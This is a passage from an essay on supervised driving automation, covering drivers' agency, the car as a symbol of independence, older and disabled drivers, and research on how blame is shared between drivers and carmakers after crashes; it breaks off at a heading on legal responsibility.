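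None of these studies measured drivers' sense of agency on a real road before an unexpected failure and then recorded whether they stepped in. The Volvo experiment came closest to such a failure, but it measured trust, which was related to crashing, rather than agency. A driver can trust a car because she feels in control of it or because she has happily given up control, so trust is not a reliable measure of agency. There is good evidence that automation makes people feel less in control, but too little to show that this feeling makes them worse at recovering from a failure, or that restoring their sense of control would make them better at it.

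### Passengers do without it

Train passengers and people in lifts give up nearly all control and come to no harm from it. Someone in a lift chooses a floor, much as the driver of an automated car might choose a destination, and lets the machine do the rest. Nobody expects her to take over if the lift fails, so her safety doesn't depend on whether she feels in control.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats a weak sense of agency as harmful in itself, leaving aside what people may value about driving. Wen and colleagues apply their argument only to someone acting as a driver or supervisor, which includes a Level 2 driver but not the rider in a Level 4 car.

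A Level 3 driver alternates between being a passenger and being the driver. She is right to feel like a passenger until a takeover request comes, but the experiments don't show whether that feeling slows her response.

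## What becomes of the car as a symbol of personal independence?

For about a century, and above all in the United States, driving has stood for running one's own life, so a person who hands it over may lose something even if she always arrives safely. With supervised automation, the owner still chooses where and when to go, but the car does the driving. Handing over the driving keeps some older and disabled people independent, but they may also be the least able to take it back.

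### How driving came to mean self-direction

Advertisers linked cars with independence early. In 1923 the Jordan Motor Car Company sold its Playboy roadster with a picture of the car racing a cowboy "somewhere west of Laramie", and the text had almost nothing about engineering. Real Life's *Take the Wheel*, an essay on American car culture, describes how carmakers also used physical movement as a metaphor for moving up in society. As suburbs, commutes and traffic grew, driving became harder to romanticise, so advertisers turned to the idea of escape and showed off-road vehicles climbing mountains.

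In *Republic of Drivers* (2008), the historian Cotten Seiler argues that people were so receptive because driving gave Americans a feeling of directing themselves when more of them worked under close supervision. During the Cold War, a motorist choosing his own route also made a convenient contrast with Soviet collectivism, and the government was building interstate highways.

For teenagers, the driving licence was a mark of adulthood. A 16-year-old who passed the test could leave home without asking for a lift, years before she could vote. But the share of American 16-year-olds with a licence was falling long before cars could steer themselves. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle found that it fell from 46% in 1983 to about a quarter in 2014. States had made it harder for teenagers to get a licence, so the fall doesn't prove that they cared less about independence.

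People outside America are attached to driving too, and not only for practical reasons. Linda Steg surveyed Dutch motorists for a 2005 paper and found that how much they drove to work had more to do with how driving felt and how the car reflected on them than with its usefulness. The sociologist Mimi Sheller argued in 2004 that such feelings grow out of family life and friendship as well as personal taste, which helps explain why practical arguments for driving less have so little effect. In 1974 the German motoring club ADAC campaigned against speed limits with the slogan "Freie Fahrt für freie Bürger" (free driving for free citizens).

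Being able to reach a place is only part of what people mean by independence. Until 2018, women in Saudi Arabia could not legally drive, and many travelled with male relatives or hired drivers. They could get around, but only with somebody else's cooperation, and some went to prison for campaigning for the right to drive.

### Crawford, Roy and the value of doing it yourself

Matthew Crawford, a philosopher who has also worked as a motorcycle mechanic, gives one of the fullest defences of the value of driving oneself in *Why We Drive* (2020). His argument begins with skill. A good driver feels what the tyres are doing and adjusts before putting it into words. Crawford thinks people need activities like this, in which physical things resist their efforts and they find out whether they are any good.

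At a busy junction without lights, drivers judge from each other's small movements who will go first. Crawford sees this as strangers practising trust and cooperation without an authority to direct them, and he thinks a society that hands such decisions to software will get worse at making them.

Crawford also argues that automation tends to spread. Once engineers have automated part of the driving, the judgement left to the driver looks like the weak point, and her skill fades with disuse, which strengthens the case for automating the rest. Bainbridge described the same loss of skill as a safety problem, but Crawford would consider it a loss even if nobody crashed.

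Alex Roy, who drove across the United States in just over 31 hours in 2006, campaigned over a similar concern. His Human Driving Association called for automated cars to keep their steering wheels, for a legal right to drive and for better driver training. Roy did not oppose the technology, and later worked for the self-driving company Argo AI.

Crawford is describing driving at its best. Someone queuing in traffic on the way to work isn't exercising much skill, though Crawford could reply that people who never do the dull driving won't be ready for the difficult kind. A more serious objection is that drivers' mistakes can hurt other people. A rock climber mostly risks her own life, while a motorist who values using her own judgement also risks the lives of pedestrians, who get nothing out of it. Slotkin (2026) argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people's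 belief that they are above-average drivers is slowing the adoption of automated cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year.

If driverless cars really are that much safer, the driver's character is hard to defend as a reason to allow human driving on every road, though there would still be a case for keeping it legal somewhere. This objection doesn't apply as easily to supervised cars, because the insurers' comparison of BMWs and Nissans found no overall safety benefit from Level 2. The owner of a supervised car may be giving up what Crawford values without making anyone safer.

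### A freedom with conditions

Drivers never had as much freedom as car advertisements suggested. They needed a public road, a licence and insurance, and a police officer could pull them over. The legal historian Sarah Seo argues in *Policing the Open Road* (2019) that the car greatly expanded police power in America, because governments needed a way to control millions of ordinary people who broke traffic laws every day.

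That freedom was also unequal. From 1936 to the 1960s, Black motorists used the *Green Book*, a guide to the hotels, restaurants and petrol stations that would serve them. Even so, they often valued their cars highly, because driving let them avoid segregated buses and trains. Real Life notes that the industry's present promises leave some people out, including undocumented immigrants who cannot get a licence.

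John Urry, a sociologist who often wrote with Sheller, went further and argued in 2004 that the car forces people to use the flexibility it gives them. Once most households can drive, shops and employers move further apart, and people have to drive to reach them. Anyone who can't drive is worse off than before and has to ask for lifts.

These replies show that drivers' independence always relied on other people and on public institutions. That doesn't mean drivers were wrong to enjoy it, but it weakens the complaint that automation will end a freedom they once had without relying on anyone else. A better question is what owners of automated cars will rely on instead, and whether they will mind.

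### Three meanings of autonomy at Nissan

Researchers at Nissan's laboratory in Silicon Valley studied a version of this question in *Autonomous Individuals in Autonomous Vehicles* (Stayton, Cefkin and Zhang, 2017). They seated 14 people in a real car with its engine removed and screens all around it. In the simulation, the car drove each participant to two imaginary meetings while they worked on a laptop or phone. On the way, roadworks or an accident blocked the lane, and getting past meant crossing a double yellow line. Participants could take over and drive past the obstacle themselves, or wait for a remote human supervisor to plot a path for the car.

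Autonomy sometimes meant freedom from driving. Emily, an administrative assistant and keen motorcyclist, looked forward to making calls in a car that drove itself, but firmly rejected a self-driving motorcycle. She wanted to drive when it was fun and not when she was tired or stuck in traffic. Several others also expected to switch the automation on and off depending on the trip, which suggests that many people who love driving could be happy with automation as long as they can choose when to use it.

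For others, autonomy meant independence, which included doing the work themselves. Several participants would more readily trust the car with their own safety than with that of friends or family, and one said he would turn the automation off if his partner were in the car. Better crash statistics might change his mind, but Stayton and colleagues conclude that responsibility, as people experience it, involves "being accountable, acting, being in command" as well as keeping the risk low. On that view, he would be looking after his partner by driving, as parents do when they drive their children to school.

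The third meaning was the machine's own autonomy, which involved more dependence on other people. A car that drives itself needs maps, data connections and, in Nissan's scheme, a remote human supervisor. One participant wasn't sure he was allowed to take over because "somebody else is in charge of my car". He felt awkward about taking away the supervisor's job, but also found it a little relaxing to have someone else in control. Another didn't want to bother the supervisor with something he could handle himself. A third wanted to be able to turn off the supervision and drive without anyone watching.

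Most of these 14 people were employees or interns at a carmaker, and several worked on automated or connected cars. Nissan was also developing the remote supervision they tried. They faced no risk of a real crash in the simulator. The study can't be used to estimate how common any of these attitudes is. It is more useful as evidence that one person can want relief from driving and still resent depending on the person or system that provides it.

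Owners of supervised cars already have a version of that dependence. Tesla currently sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a subscription. CleanTechnica's *What Tesla Full Self Driving V14 Still Can't Do* (2026) was written by an 86-year-old who could not run the latest version on an older Tesla because its computer was obsolete. A person who can manage long trips only with the help of software needs the company to keep supporting it, whereas someone who learned to drive in 1960 could still use that skill in any car on sale 40 years later.

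### The duty without the driving

The backup role combines these losses in an unusual way. Here is what each arrangement asks of the person in the car:

| Role | Does the driving | Must watch the road | Must be fit to drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver without automation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backup driver at Level 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Backup driver at Level 3 | Only when needed | No | Yes |
| Passenger in a driverless taxi | No | No | No |

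The owner of a Level 2 car gives up the pleasure and skill of driving, as a taxi passenger does, but unlike the passenger she can't read, sleep or have a drink. She has to watch the road and stay sober, even though nothing she does from minute to minute improves how the car drives. Crawford's argument therefore applies more strongly to her than to the taxi passenger, who can at least turn her attention to other things.

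Many owners would object that they like automation because watching is less tiring than steering and holding a speed for hours. They still choose the route and can take the wheel on a mountain road, so they keep most of what Emily wanted. But they still have a duty to supervise the car, and people who feel released from it may stop watching.

The American football coach Kyle Shanahan had used Tesla's system for years before he crashed into oncoming traffic in 2026. According to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, he bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly assuming that the system was on, so neither he nor the system was driving. He broke bones and suffered a concussion. He said afterwards that, as a passenger reasonably might, he used to have "zero worries" at 20 miles an hour on Autopilot.

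### Those with the most to gain

For people who find driving difficult, being able to hand it over can matter far more than the pleasure of driving. NHTSA's *Older Drivers* reports that people aged 65 and over made up 23% of licensed American drivers in 2024, up from 18% in 2015. Many have no good alternative to the car. In a national poll of older adults, 44% had got lifts from friends or family in the previous six months, while only 14% had used public transport, according to the University of Michigan's *Poll shows older drivers aren’t planning for post-driving futures* (2025).

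Some older drivers have found an alternative in supervised automation. Payne (2026) interviewed Dick Amacher, a 78-year-old retired General Motors engineer, for *Forget rideshare. How seniors are using Teslas for transportation*. Amacher lets his Teslas drive 98% of the time. He says the system drives as well as he does and spots stop signs behind low branches before he does. The CleanTechnica writer still makes a couple of cross-country trips a year. Burns, in a newspaper-style column about buying food for Christmas dinner in Texas, describes the car backing out of its space and driving through a supermarket car park full of trolleys and children. He predicts that one of the indignities of old age will end.

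Tesla advertises this benefit in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026), the story of the 93-year-old whose duty to watch the road appears in the fine print. She can now visit her son, who lives 400 miles away. At an average of 65 mph, she would supervise the car for more than six hours each way, not counting stops, far beyond Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

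Other testimonials come from people with disabilities. Carscoops reports that Tesla reposted one from a man with cerebral palsy who said the system let him go wherever he wanted, and that the company called the system "a guardian angel for you, and others on the road". Electrek (2026) reports that in March Tesla promoted an interview with a man who was losing his eyesight and had bought a Cybertruck specifically for the software. But at Level 2, the driver is supposed to protect everyone from the system's mistakes.

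Carscoops also summarises a *New York Times* report from September that quotes Carolyn McBride, a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night. She says her car stopped her from hitting a pedestrian. That may well be true, but automatic emergency braking can also stop a car for a pedestrian while a person is driving, so her story doesn't show that she needed to hand over the steering. All these accounts also come from satisfied customers. Someone whose car had failed at the wrong moment would be less likely to appear in an advertisement, and might not have survived to write a column.

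### Which abilities does a rescue need?

Disabilities affect backup drivers in different ways. A person with arthritis may see the road well but find two hours of steering painful, so a car that steers itself suits her, provided she can still turn the wheel hard for a second or two. A person with failing sight can turn the wheel easily but may not see a stopped car. The automation takes over the steering, which she could still do, and leaves her to watch the road, which she can't do well.

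A few researchers have begun to look at the second case. Envision's *ERI Publishes Documented Case of a Driver Who is Low Vision* describes one such driver who uses car automation, and says the researcher is recruiting others across the country. According to a 2026 medical review, *Visual Impairment and Driving in Older Adults*, partly and fully automated cars may help preserve people's mobility, but their effectiveness on real roads remains to be established. Larger studies could miss the problem altogether. Barnes, Davis and Siegel (2026) point out in *Driving Accessibility* that research on driver assistance seldom records whether participants have a disability, and that SAE's levels of automation don't mention accessibility.

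There is more evidence on age, but it conflicts. Liang and colleagues cite one experiment in which older drivers took longer to take over and another in which age made no significant difference. In *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving*, a simulator study of 76 drivers, the older ones took longer to respond and make decisions, though 20 seconds' notice was enough. That is almost three times the usual notice in experiments, and a car travelling at 74.7 mph would cover 668 metres in that time. NC State University's *Older Adults No Slower Than Young Adults at Taking Control* reports no such delay among older drivers, but the two age groups differed on several measures of how well they drove after taking over.

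Hajian, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Conditionally Automated Vehicle Driving Performance Across Different Cognitive Groups*, tested 27 people in their seventies, seven of whom had mild cognitive impairment or very mild dementia. They found no significant difference between the groups in their responses to takeover requests. With only seven impaired drivers, they could easily have missed a large difference, as they acknowledge. Each person also got four requests in ten minutes, so nobody had time to stop paying attention.

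Almost all of this research concerns older people who get a request to take over, but older people are buying Level 2 cars, which can fail without warning. Nobody seems to have tested whether an 80-year-old notices that her car isn't braking.

### A poor backup or a poor driver

Someone who would be a bad backup may still have reason to use the system, because she may also be a bad driver. IIHS's *Older drivers* links greater physical, cognitive or visual impairment to a higher risk of crashing, with difficulties especially likely in left turns, merging and lane changes. The car could do those manoeuvres for her.

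Guy Mangiamele, who runs a car-testing firm, told the *New York Times* that Tesla's system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before it got something wrong. Take the longer distance, and suppose that one in 100 of these mistakes would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. With no help at all, the car would then crash once in 100,000 miles. How many of those mistakes the driver needs to catch depends on how well she drives by hand:

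| Her crash rate when driving by hand | Share of dangerous mistakes she must catch to be safer with the automation |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 miles | None |
| 1 in 200,000 miles | More than 50% |
| 1 in 500,000 miles | More than 80% |

Apart from Mangiamele's rough guess, these numbers are made up, but the pattern would hold with any others. The worse someone drives, the less she has to do as a backup for the automation to be an improvement on her own driving. This is the best argument for letting impaired drivers use supervised systems, and it's why the testimonials can't simply be dismissed as reckless.

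It has two weaknesses. The woman in the top row shouldn't be driving by hand. If she would otherwise have stopped driving, the automation should be compared with a taxi, a lift from her son or staying at home. In that case, it adds a car to the road that crashes five times as often per mile as the one in the bottom row.

People may also drive much more. Suppose the woman in the middle row used to drive 2,000 miles a year, in daylight and close to home. With automation she catches 75% of the dangerous mistakes, which halves her risk per mile, but she now drives 10,000 miles a year, including at night. She will have two and a half times as many crashes each year. She might reasonably accept that in exchange for seeing her family, but the pedestrians she passes have not agreed to it. Some of her new trips, however, will replace trips somebody else would have made to fetch her.

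Supervised automation does nothing for people who can't get a licence, however good it becomes. DREDF, an American disability rights organisation, notes that many disabled people cannot drive, cannot get a licence or cannot afford a car that takes a wheelchair. Barnes and colleagues point out that Article 20 of the UN's disability convention recognises a right to personal mobility. A car that needs a backup driver can't provide that mobility to someone who can't act as the backup. Waymo, whose taxis have no driver, applies the old imagery of the car as freedom to these customers. Its *Working to make our roads accessible and safe for everyone* begins with songs and films about the freedom of American roads, then turns to blind and disabled people who have had little of that freedom.

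### Who is willing to stop driving?

In the University of Michigan's poll, 84% of people aged 65 and over drove at least once a week. About 81% of the older drivers were very confident in their ability, and fewer than half had a plan for when they could no longer drive safely. Drivers this confident are unlikely to think of themselves as poor backups for an automated car, even if their doctors do.

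Younger people hesitate as well, for different reasons. In early 2025 the American motoring club AAA found that only 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving car, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. Surveys like this measure fear more than love of driving, and fear may fade as people get used to the cars. Someone who enjoys driving would still have a reason to drive even if self-driving cars were perfectly safe.

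Japan shows how quickly older people's willingness to give up driving can change. In April 2019, an 87-year-old driver in Tokyo killed a young mother and her three-year-old daughter, and about 600,000 people gave up their licences that year, a record. Many could rely on trains and buses, unlike people in rural Japan and most of America. Since 2022, Japanese drivers who don't want to stop altogether can choose a licence restricted to cars with automatic emergency braking and protection against pressing the wrong pedal. They still do all the driving, and the car intervenes when they make a mistake.

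## Who gets the blame when both fail, and is it deserved?

When an automated car makes a mistake and its driver fails to correct it, people who hear about the crash mostly blame the driver. Whether she deserves the blame depends on what she could have done in the seconds before the crash and on what she knew when she switched the system on.

### Whom people blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and six colleagues asked people to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. When a human and a machine shared control of the car, one was the main driver and the other was the backup. In the crashes that most resemble a Level 2 failure, the main driver kept going towards the pedestrian and the backup did nothing. Participants rated the human and the machine from 0 to 100 for blame, and in the first three studies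 also for causing the death.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Mock newspaper article | 2.6 |

The human got more blame in every study, but only slightly more in the last one, which used a representative sample of Americans. The fourth and fifth studies used the same kind of article, so their results probably differ because the participants did. The direction of the effect is well supported, but the effect may be small among the general public.

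In the first study, when both drivers failed, participants blamed the main machine less if its backup was a human. Its average blame rating was 68 with a second machine as backup and 57 with a human, though it did exactly the same thing in both cases. When the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed the backup whether it was a human or a machine, so they were not simply harsher on humans.

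Awad and Levine's team expected juries to put too little blame on carmakers when both the driver and the car had failed. Jurors in an early California trial did blame the driver's distraction (CarExpert, *California jury finds against plaintiff in Tesla Autopilot case*). But in 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly to blame for a fatal crash (Axios, *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry*).

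In a Dutch experiment, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested whether people make allowances for a driver who couldn't have prevented the crash (*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, 2022). Each of 250 people read one of five versions of a story. A car drives itself well for a long time, meets a situation it can't handle and tells its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. She fails to, and the car crashes. In one version she had been watching the road. In the others she had been looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

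Participants held Robyn far more responsible than anyone else. On a 100-point scale, the car's estimated rating was about 65 points below hers and the manufacturer's about 56 below. Participants rated Robyn roughly ten points higher when she was distracted, but they gave her most of the blame even when she was attentive. They recognised that distraction made her less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash, yet those who thought her less able to avoid it did not hold her less responsible.

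That is less odd than it sounds, since Robyn's inability to brake in time hardly excuses her if she caused it by reading the news. But participants blamed her about equally whether she had chosen to read or her mind had wandered, which is harder to defend. The wording of the question may have contributed to this. Beckers and colleagues asked how "responsible" each party was, and someone could give Robyn a high score because avoiding the crash was her job, without thinking she deserved condemnation.

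People do take some account of how much control the driver had. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, surveyed 1,657 people in China and South Korea about crashes in which the human was a supervisor, a backup driver or only a passenger. The more automated the car, the less responsibility participants gave the human, partly because they thought she had less control. When a backup driver and the car both failed, they wanted the driver and the manufacturer to share responsibility. Together with the Dutch results, this suggests that people make allowances for the driver's official role but not for how that role affects her attention. In *Not in Control, but Liable*, a later paper from the same research, participants gave some responsibility even to users of driverless cars, because they expected users to foresee that using one might cause harm.

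*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three newer studies, with 628 people, in which participants blamed whoever had broken a rule, human or machine. The studies did not directly repeat either earlier experiment. Their humans and machines acted independently, with neither supervising the other, so the extra blame for humans may arise only when the two share control. Blaming one party more was also associated with blaming the other less.

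Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about a self-driving ambulance that needs nobody at the wheel. For a crash on a non-emergency trip, 21 held the crew on board primarily responsible, a position they might end up in themselves. The survey covered only one fire station and didn't specify how the crash happened or whether the crew could have intervened. The staff may have been thinking of their professional duty to a patient. One of them said they wouldn't use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash during it.

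### The moral crumple zone

Experiments on individual judgements leave out the institutions that decide what counts as a failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) makes those institutions central to its argument. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

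A moral crumple zone can form without anyone choosing a scapegoat, because the way people design, certify and report on a system can leave the nearest human as the only part that can be at fault. Elish gives the example of aircraft autopilots, which count as working correctly as long as they give the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. On Air France 447 the airspeed probes failed, but the autopilot did not malfunction by the standards of its certification. No certificate covered how the autopilot and the crew worked together, which left the pilots to take the blame. American rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computers handle.

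Level 2 cars have a similar arrangement. SAE expects the driver to catch anything the system misses because of a design limit, and doesn't count the miss as a system failure. That is why Ford could say, after two fatal crashes involving its cars, that investigators had found no defects.

News coverage can direct blame the same way. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off cooling water pumps because they thought the system had too much water. No instrument in the control room directly showed the water level, but journalists blamed human error in their headlines. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The first reports were about a self-driving car, but coverage turned to the safety operator after video of her glancing down came out. Investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that Uber's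 system disabled the car's own emergency braking while the system was driving.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and that the public heard of the accidents nearly two years after the first one, once investigators had traced it to the manufacturer. By her reasoning, operators are most exposed to blame when the public hears of an accident immediately and the operator appears to have been able to stop it. The driver of an automated car, who has a brake pedal, is in that position.

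Elish relies on a few famous accidents and the headlines about them, so she can't show how often this happens. Calling a driver a "moral crumple zone" also assumes that the driver gets more blame than they deserve. A critic would dispute that, and settling it takes a separate argument.

### What the driver could do, and what she knew

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for an outcome. The person must have had enough control over it, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what they were doing and what might follow. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who excused acts done under force or in ignorance.

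A driver needs more than a brake pedal to have control. Beckers and colleagues define a driver's ability as having the competence, the skill and the opportunity to act, which includes enough time. Even if the driver on the motorway trip was watching the road when the van moved aside, she had only about one second to react, and the average driver needs almost three. She doesn't meet the control condition, so she doesn't deserve blame for the crash, however guilty she feels.

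An attentive driver with more time is harder to judge. Most of the drivers on Volvo's test track avoided the object, so the 21 who hit it probably had enough control to steer around it if they had decided to. They knew that the car had limits, but some still expected it to act. Those drivers were mistaken about whether they or the car needed to act, and most of us would blame them much less for that than for deciding to risk other people's lives.

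The distracted driver in San Antonio had far more opportunity to brake. He had almost ten seconds to start, and he ran out of time only because he kept going back to the screen.

The driver knew he was supposed to watch the road, but the owner's manual hadn't warned him that the cruise control didn't respond to stopped cars at high speed. He may have known he was breaking a rule without knowing how dangerous that was on that road at that speed. This reduces his blame but doesn't remove it, since the reason for the rule is that nobody can list every situation the car will get wrong.

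### Tracing the blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver who can't steer straight has lost control of his car, but nobody accepts that as an excuse, because he chose to drink and then to drive. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for this way of assigning responsibility, in which someone who lacks control or knowledge when the harm happens is held responsible because of an earlier moment when she had both.

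Many of the Dutch participants wrote that Robyn had voluntarily bought or used a partially automated car and had committed herself to supervising it, and that the manual had told her what to expect. On this view, it doesn't matter that she was unable to respond in the final seconds, because she had accepted a duty to remain able to respond.

The argument is strongest when the choice is recent and specific. Eight seconds before the crash, the San Antonio driver's car alerted him to look up. He did, and he could have waited almost six more seconds to start braking hard and still stopped in time, but he went back to the screen. His responsibility can be traced to that choice, so there is no need to trace it to when he switched on BlueCruise or bought the car.

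The main reply is that tracing works only if the person could have foreseen, at the earlier moment, roughly what would go wrong. The philosopher Manuel Vargas made this objection to tracing arguments in general in 2005. Everyone knows that alcohol impairs driving, but far fewer people know that supervising a reliable machine does too, and drivers have trouble noticing this impairment in themselves. Beckers and colleagues call the resulting failures "unwitting omissions" because the driver doesn't realise she has become less able to do her job.

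Experience doesn't correct this ignorance, because each time drivers look away from the road without harm, looking away seems safe. Marketing can reinforce that impression. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, argues that carmakers who have worked to win the public's trust in these systems are probably wrong to hold the driver fully responsible. In an older survey by MIT and the research firm J.D. Power, most of 4,000 car owners wrongly thought that driver assistance made a car fully self-driving, according to Streetsblog USA's *Most Drivers Don't Know the Difference Between AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* (2021). Wrong survey answers don't prove that drivers will stop watching the road, but they make it harder to assume that buyers knew what they were agreeing to.

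Some drivers do notice that they are becoming less vigilant, however. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and an early version of Full Self-Driving. One had grown comfortable with the system and said, "I don't fully pay a attention anymore". Another felt less prepared to intervene on Autopilot because it had made fewer mistakes. These drivers can foresee their own loss of vigilance, so if one of them keeps using the system in the same way and hits somebody, pleading ignorance won't help much.

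The reply is also a weaker defense of a driver who picks up a phone than of one whose mind wanders. Most people know that using a phone at the wheel is dangerous, even if they underestimate the danger when the car is steering. A driver whose mind wanders hasn't chosen to do something she knows is dangerous. Her responsibility comes only from pressing a button that the law allowed and the manufacturer encouraged her to press. The Dutch participants treated the two drivers about the same, but the public's blame is hardest to justify when it falls on the driver whose mind wandered.

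A driver who switches on the system still promises to supervise it, and she may deserve blame for breaking that promise. But the carmaker asked for the promise, and it has access to four decades of research showing how badly people keep it. Someone who accepts a promise knowing that it will probably be broken shares responsibility when it is. This supports blaming the carmaker as well as the driver, but not blaming the driver for a lapse of attention as if she had closed her eyes on purpose.

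### When nobody seems to be responsible

Even if the driver often lacks control or knowledge, the manufacturer may not be to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does if it learns as it operates. The makers don't write the rules such a machine ends up following, and neither they nor its users can fully predict what it will do. Matthias argued that if nobody had enough control over what the machine did, nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. He called this a responsibility gap, and thought that society must either live with such gaps or do without the machines. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines the gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

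This is almost the reverse of Elish's problem, in which a particular person gets too much of the blame. But the two problems are connected, because when no one is clearly responsible for a death, people who want somebody to answer for it may blame whoever was sitting closest to the controls.

Matthias's argument doesn't fit the Ford crashes well, because Ford's engineers set the cruise control's limits deliberately and so knew when it would not respond. It fits better when a system has learned to drive from examples, because its engineers may be unable to say why it ran a particular red light. They can still predict that it will sometimes make such mistakes, and the company still decides whether to sell it and whom to rely on to catch the mistakes. The responsibility gap therefore applies much more to the individual mistake than to the decision to put the car on the road.

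In 2015, Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin considered making users of self-driving cars liable for failing to pay attention and step in. They objected that such liability is fair only if the user has a real chance of preventing the accident. Telling someone that her inattention killed a person, when attention would have made no difference, is a kind of defamation. The objection applies to the driver with one second to respond.

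They preferred to hold users responsible for taking part in a risky practice. Everyone who uses a self-driving car exposes other people to a small risk, and luck largely determines whose car hits somebody. They therefore proposed that all users share the cost of accidents, through a tax or compulsory insurance, without treating the unlucky ones as criminals.

Their proposal was meant for cars whose users have no duty to intervene. It applies only partly to Level 2, where some users watch the road and others watch a screen, so they don't all impose the same risk. But luck matters at Level 2 too. Many BlueCruise drivers have presumably looked at the centre screen for as long as the San Antonio driver did without crashing. If people deserve blame for the risks they take, those drivers deserve as much as he does. Pooled insurance could compensate victims without treating unlucky drivers as more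 blameworthy than lucky ones who took the same risk, but it would do nothing to discourage drivers from watching the screen.

### Meaningful human control in one crash

Another approach is to design systems so that responsibility gaps don't arise. Campaigners and governments began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates over autonomous weapons, where a soldier might approve a machine's choice of target without being able to judge it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) turned the phrase into two conditions and suggested applying them to self-driving cars.

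Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, it must always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human involved in its design or operation. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. (The tracing argument about drunk drivers is used to judge a person after a crash. The tracing condition is a requirement on how people build and use a system beforehand.)

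On this account, holding the wheel is neither necessary nor sufficient for having control. George and colleagues used a version of the standard that requires humans to have both the authority and the ability to control the outcome. A Level 2 driver always has the authority, but after half an hour on a quiet motorway she may no longer have the ability. This version also requires a clear definition of the circumstances in which it is morally acceptable for the system to run, and some means of restricting the system to those circumstances.

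The Florida verdict arose from a 2019 crash in which George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot while on the phone to an airline. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he dropped the phone and bent down to find it, and the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet. He had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph in a 45 mph zone, and had repeatedly set off the system's inattention warnings. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury that the car had detected the end of the road and failed to respond, while Tesla blamed driver error (Insurance Journal, 2025).

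Whether a car meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count, and which ones. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the condition to cars like McGee's, which a person and a computer take turns driving. A driver has immediate reasons, such as wanting to go faster, and more distant ones, such as wanting to arrive without hurting anybody. McGee's car responded to his foot on the accelerator. If the lawyers were right, it also detected that the road was ending and did nothing about it. Tesla could fairly defend the speed by saying that a car which overruled the accelerator would take control away from its driver. But that doesn't explain why Autopilot would run on a road it wasn't suited to, where the designers' own reasons for limiting its use had no effect on the car.

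Suryana's interviews suggest that such mismatches also occur without a crash. Drivers described emergency braking that sometimes prevented a collision, sometimes missed debris and sometimes activated when nothing was there. In other cases the system worked as Tesla specified but alarmed drivers who expected it to behave differently, for example by braking hard for a turning car 200 metres ahead.

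The tracing condition requires one person who could understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for it. If that person must also have been able to act in time, it is doubtful that anyone in McGee's case qualifies. The crash seems easy to trace to McGee, who knew that he wasn't watching the road while he felt around on the floor for his phone and could have left it there. It also traces back to the people at Tesla who decided where Autopilot could operate. But McGee, the only one who could reach the brake, understood the system's limits far less well than the engineers did.

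Suryana and colleagues treated the driver as accountable because Tesla's instructions assign responsibility to the driver, and they found that drivers who discussed the matter agreed. Their agreement is weak evidence that drivers deserve the blame. A driver can sincerely accept responsibility for a car without being able to take over safely when the automation fails, and accepting the company's terms doesn't give her that ability.

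McGee chose to reach for the phone, and Tesla chose to let the system run on that road. Each choice made the other more dangerous, so Tesla deserves no less blame for its choice even if McGee is fully to blame for his.

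## Whom does the law hold responsible?

In most countries, the person in the driver's seat of a Level 2 car is legally its driver, even while the car steers and brakes. Germany, Britain and China have passed or drafted laws that partly change this, but only for cars that don't need constant supervision.

### Autopilots and cruise control

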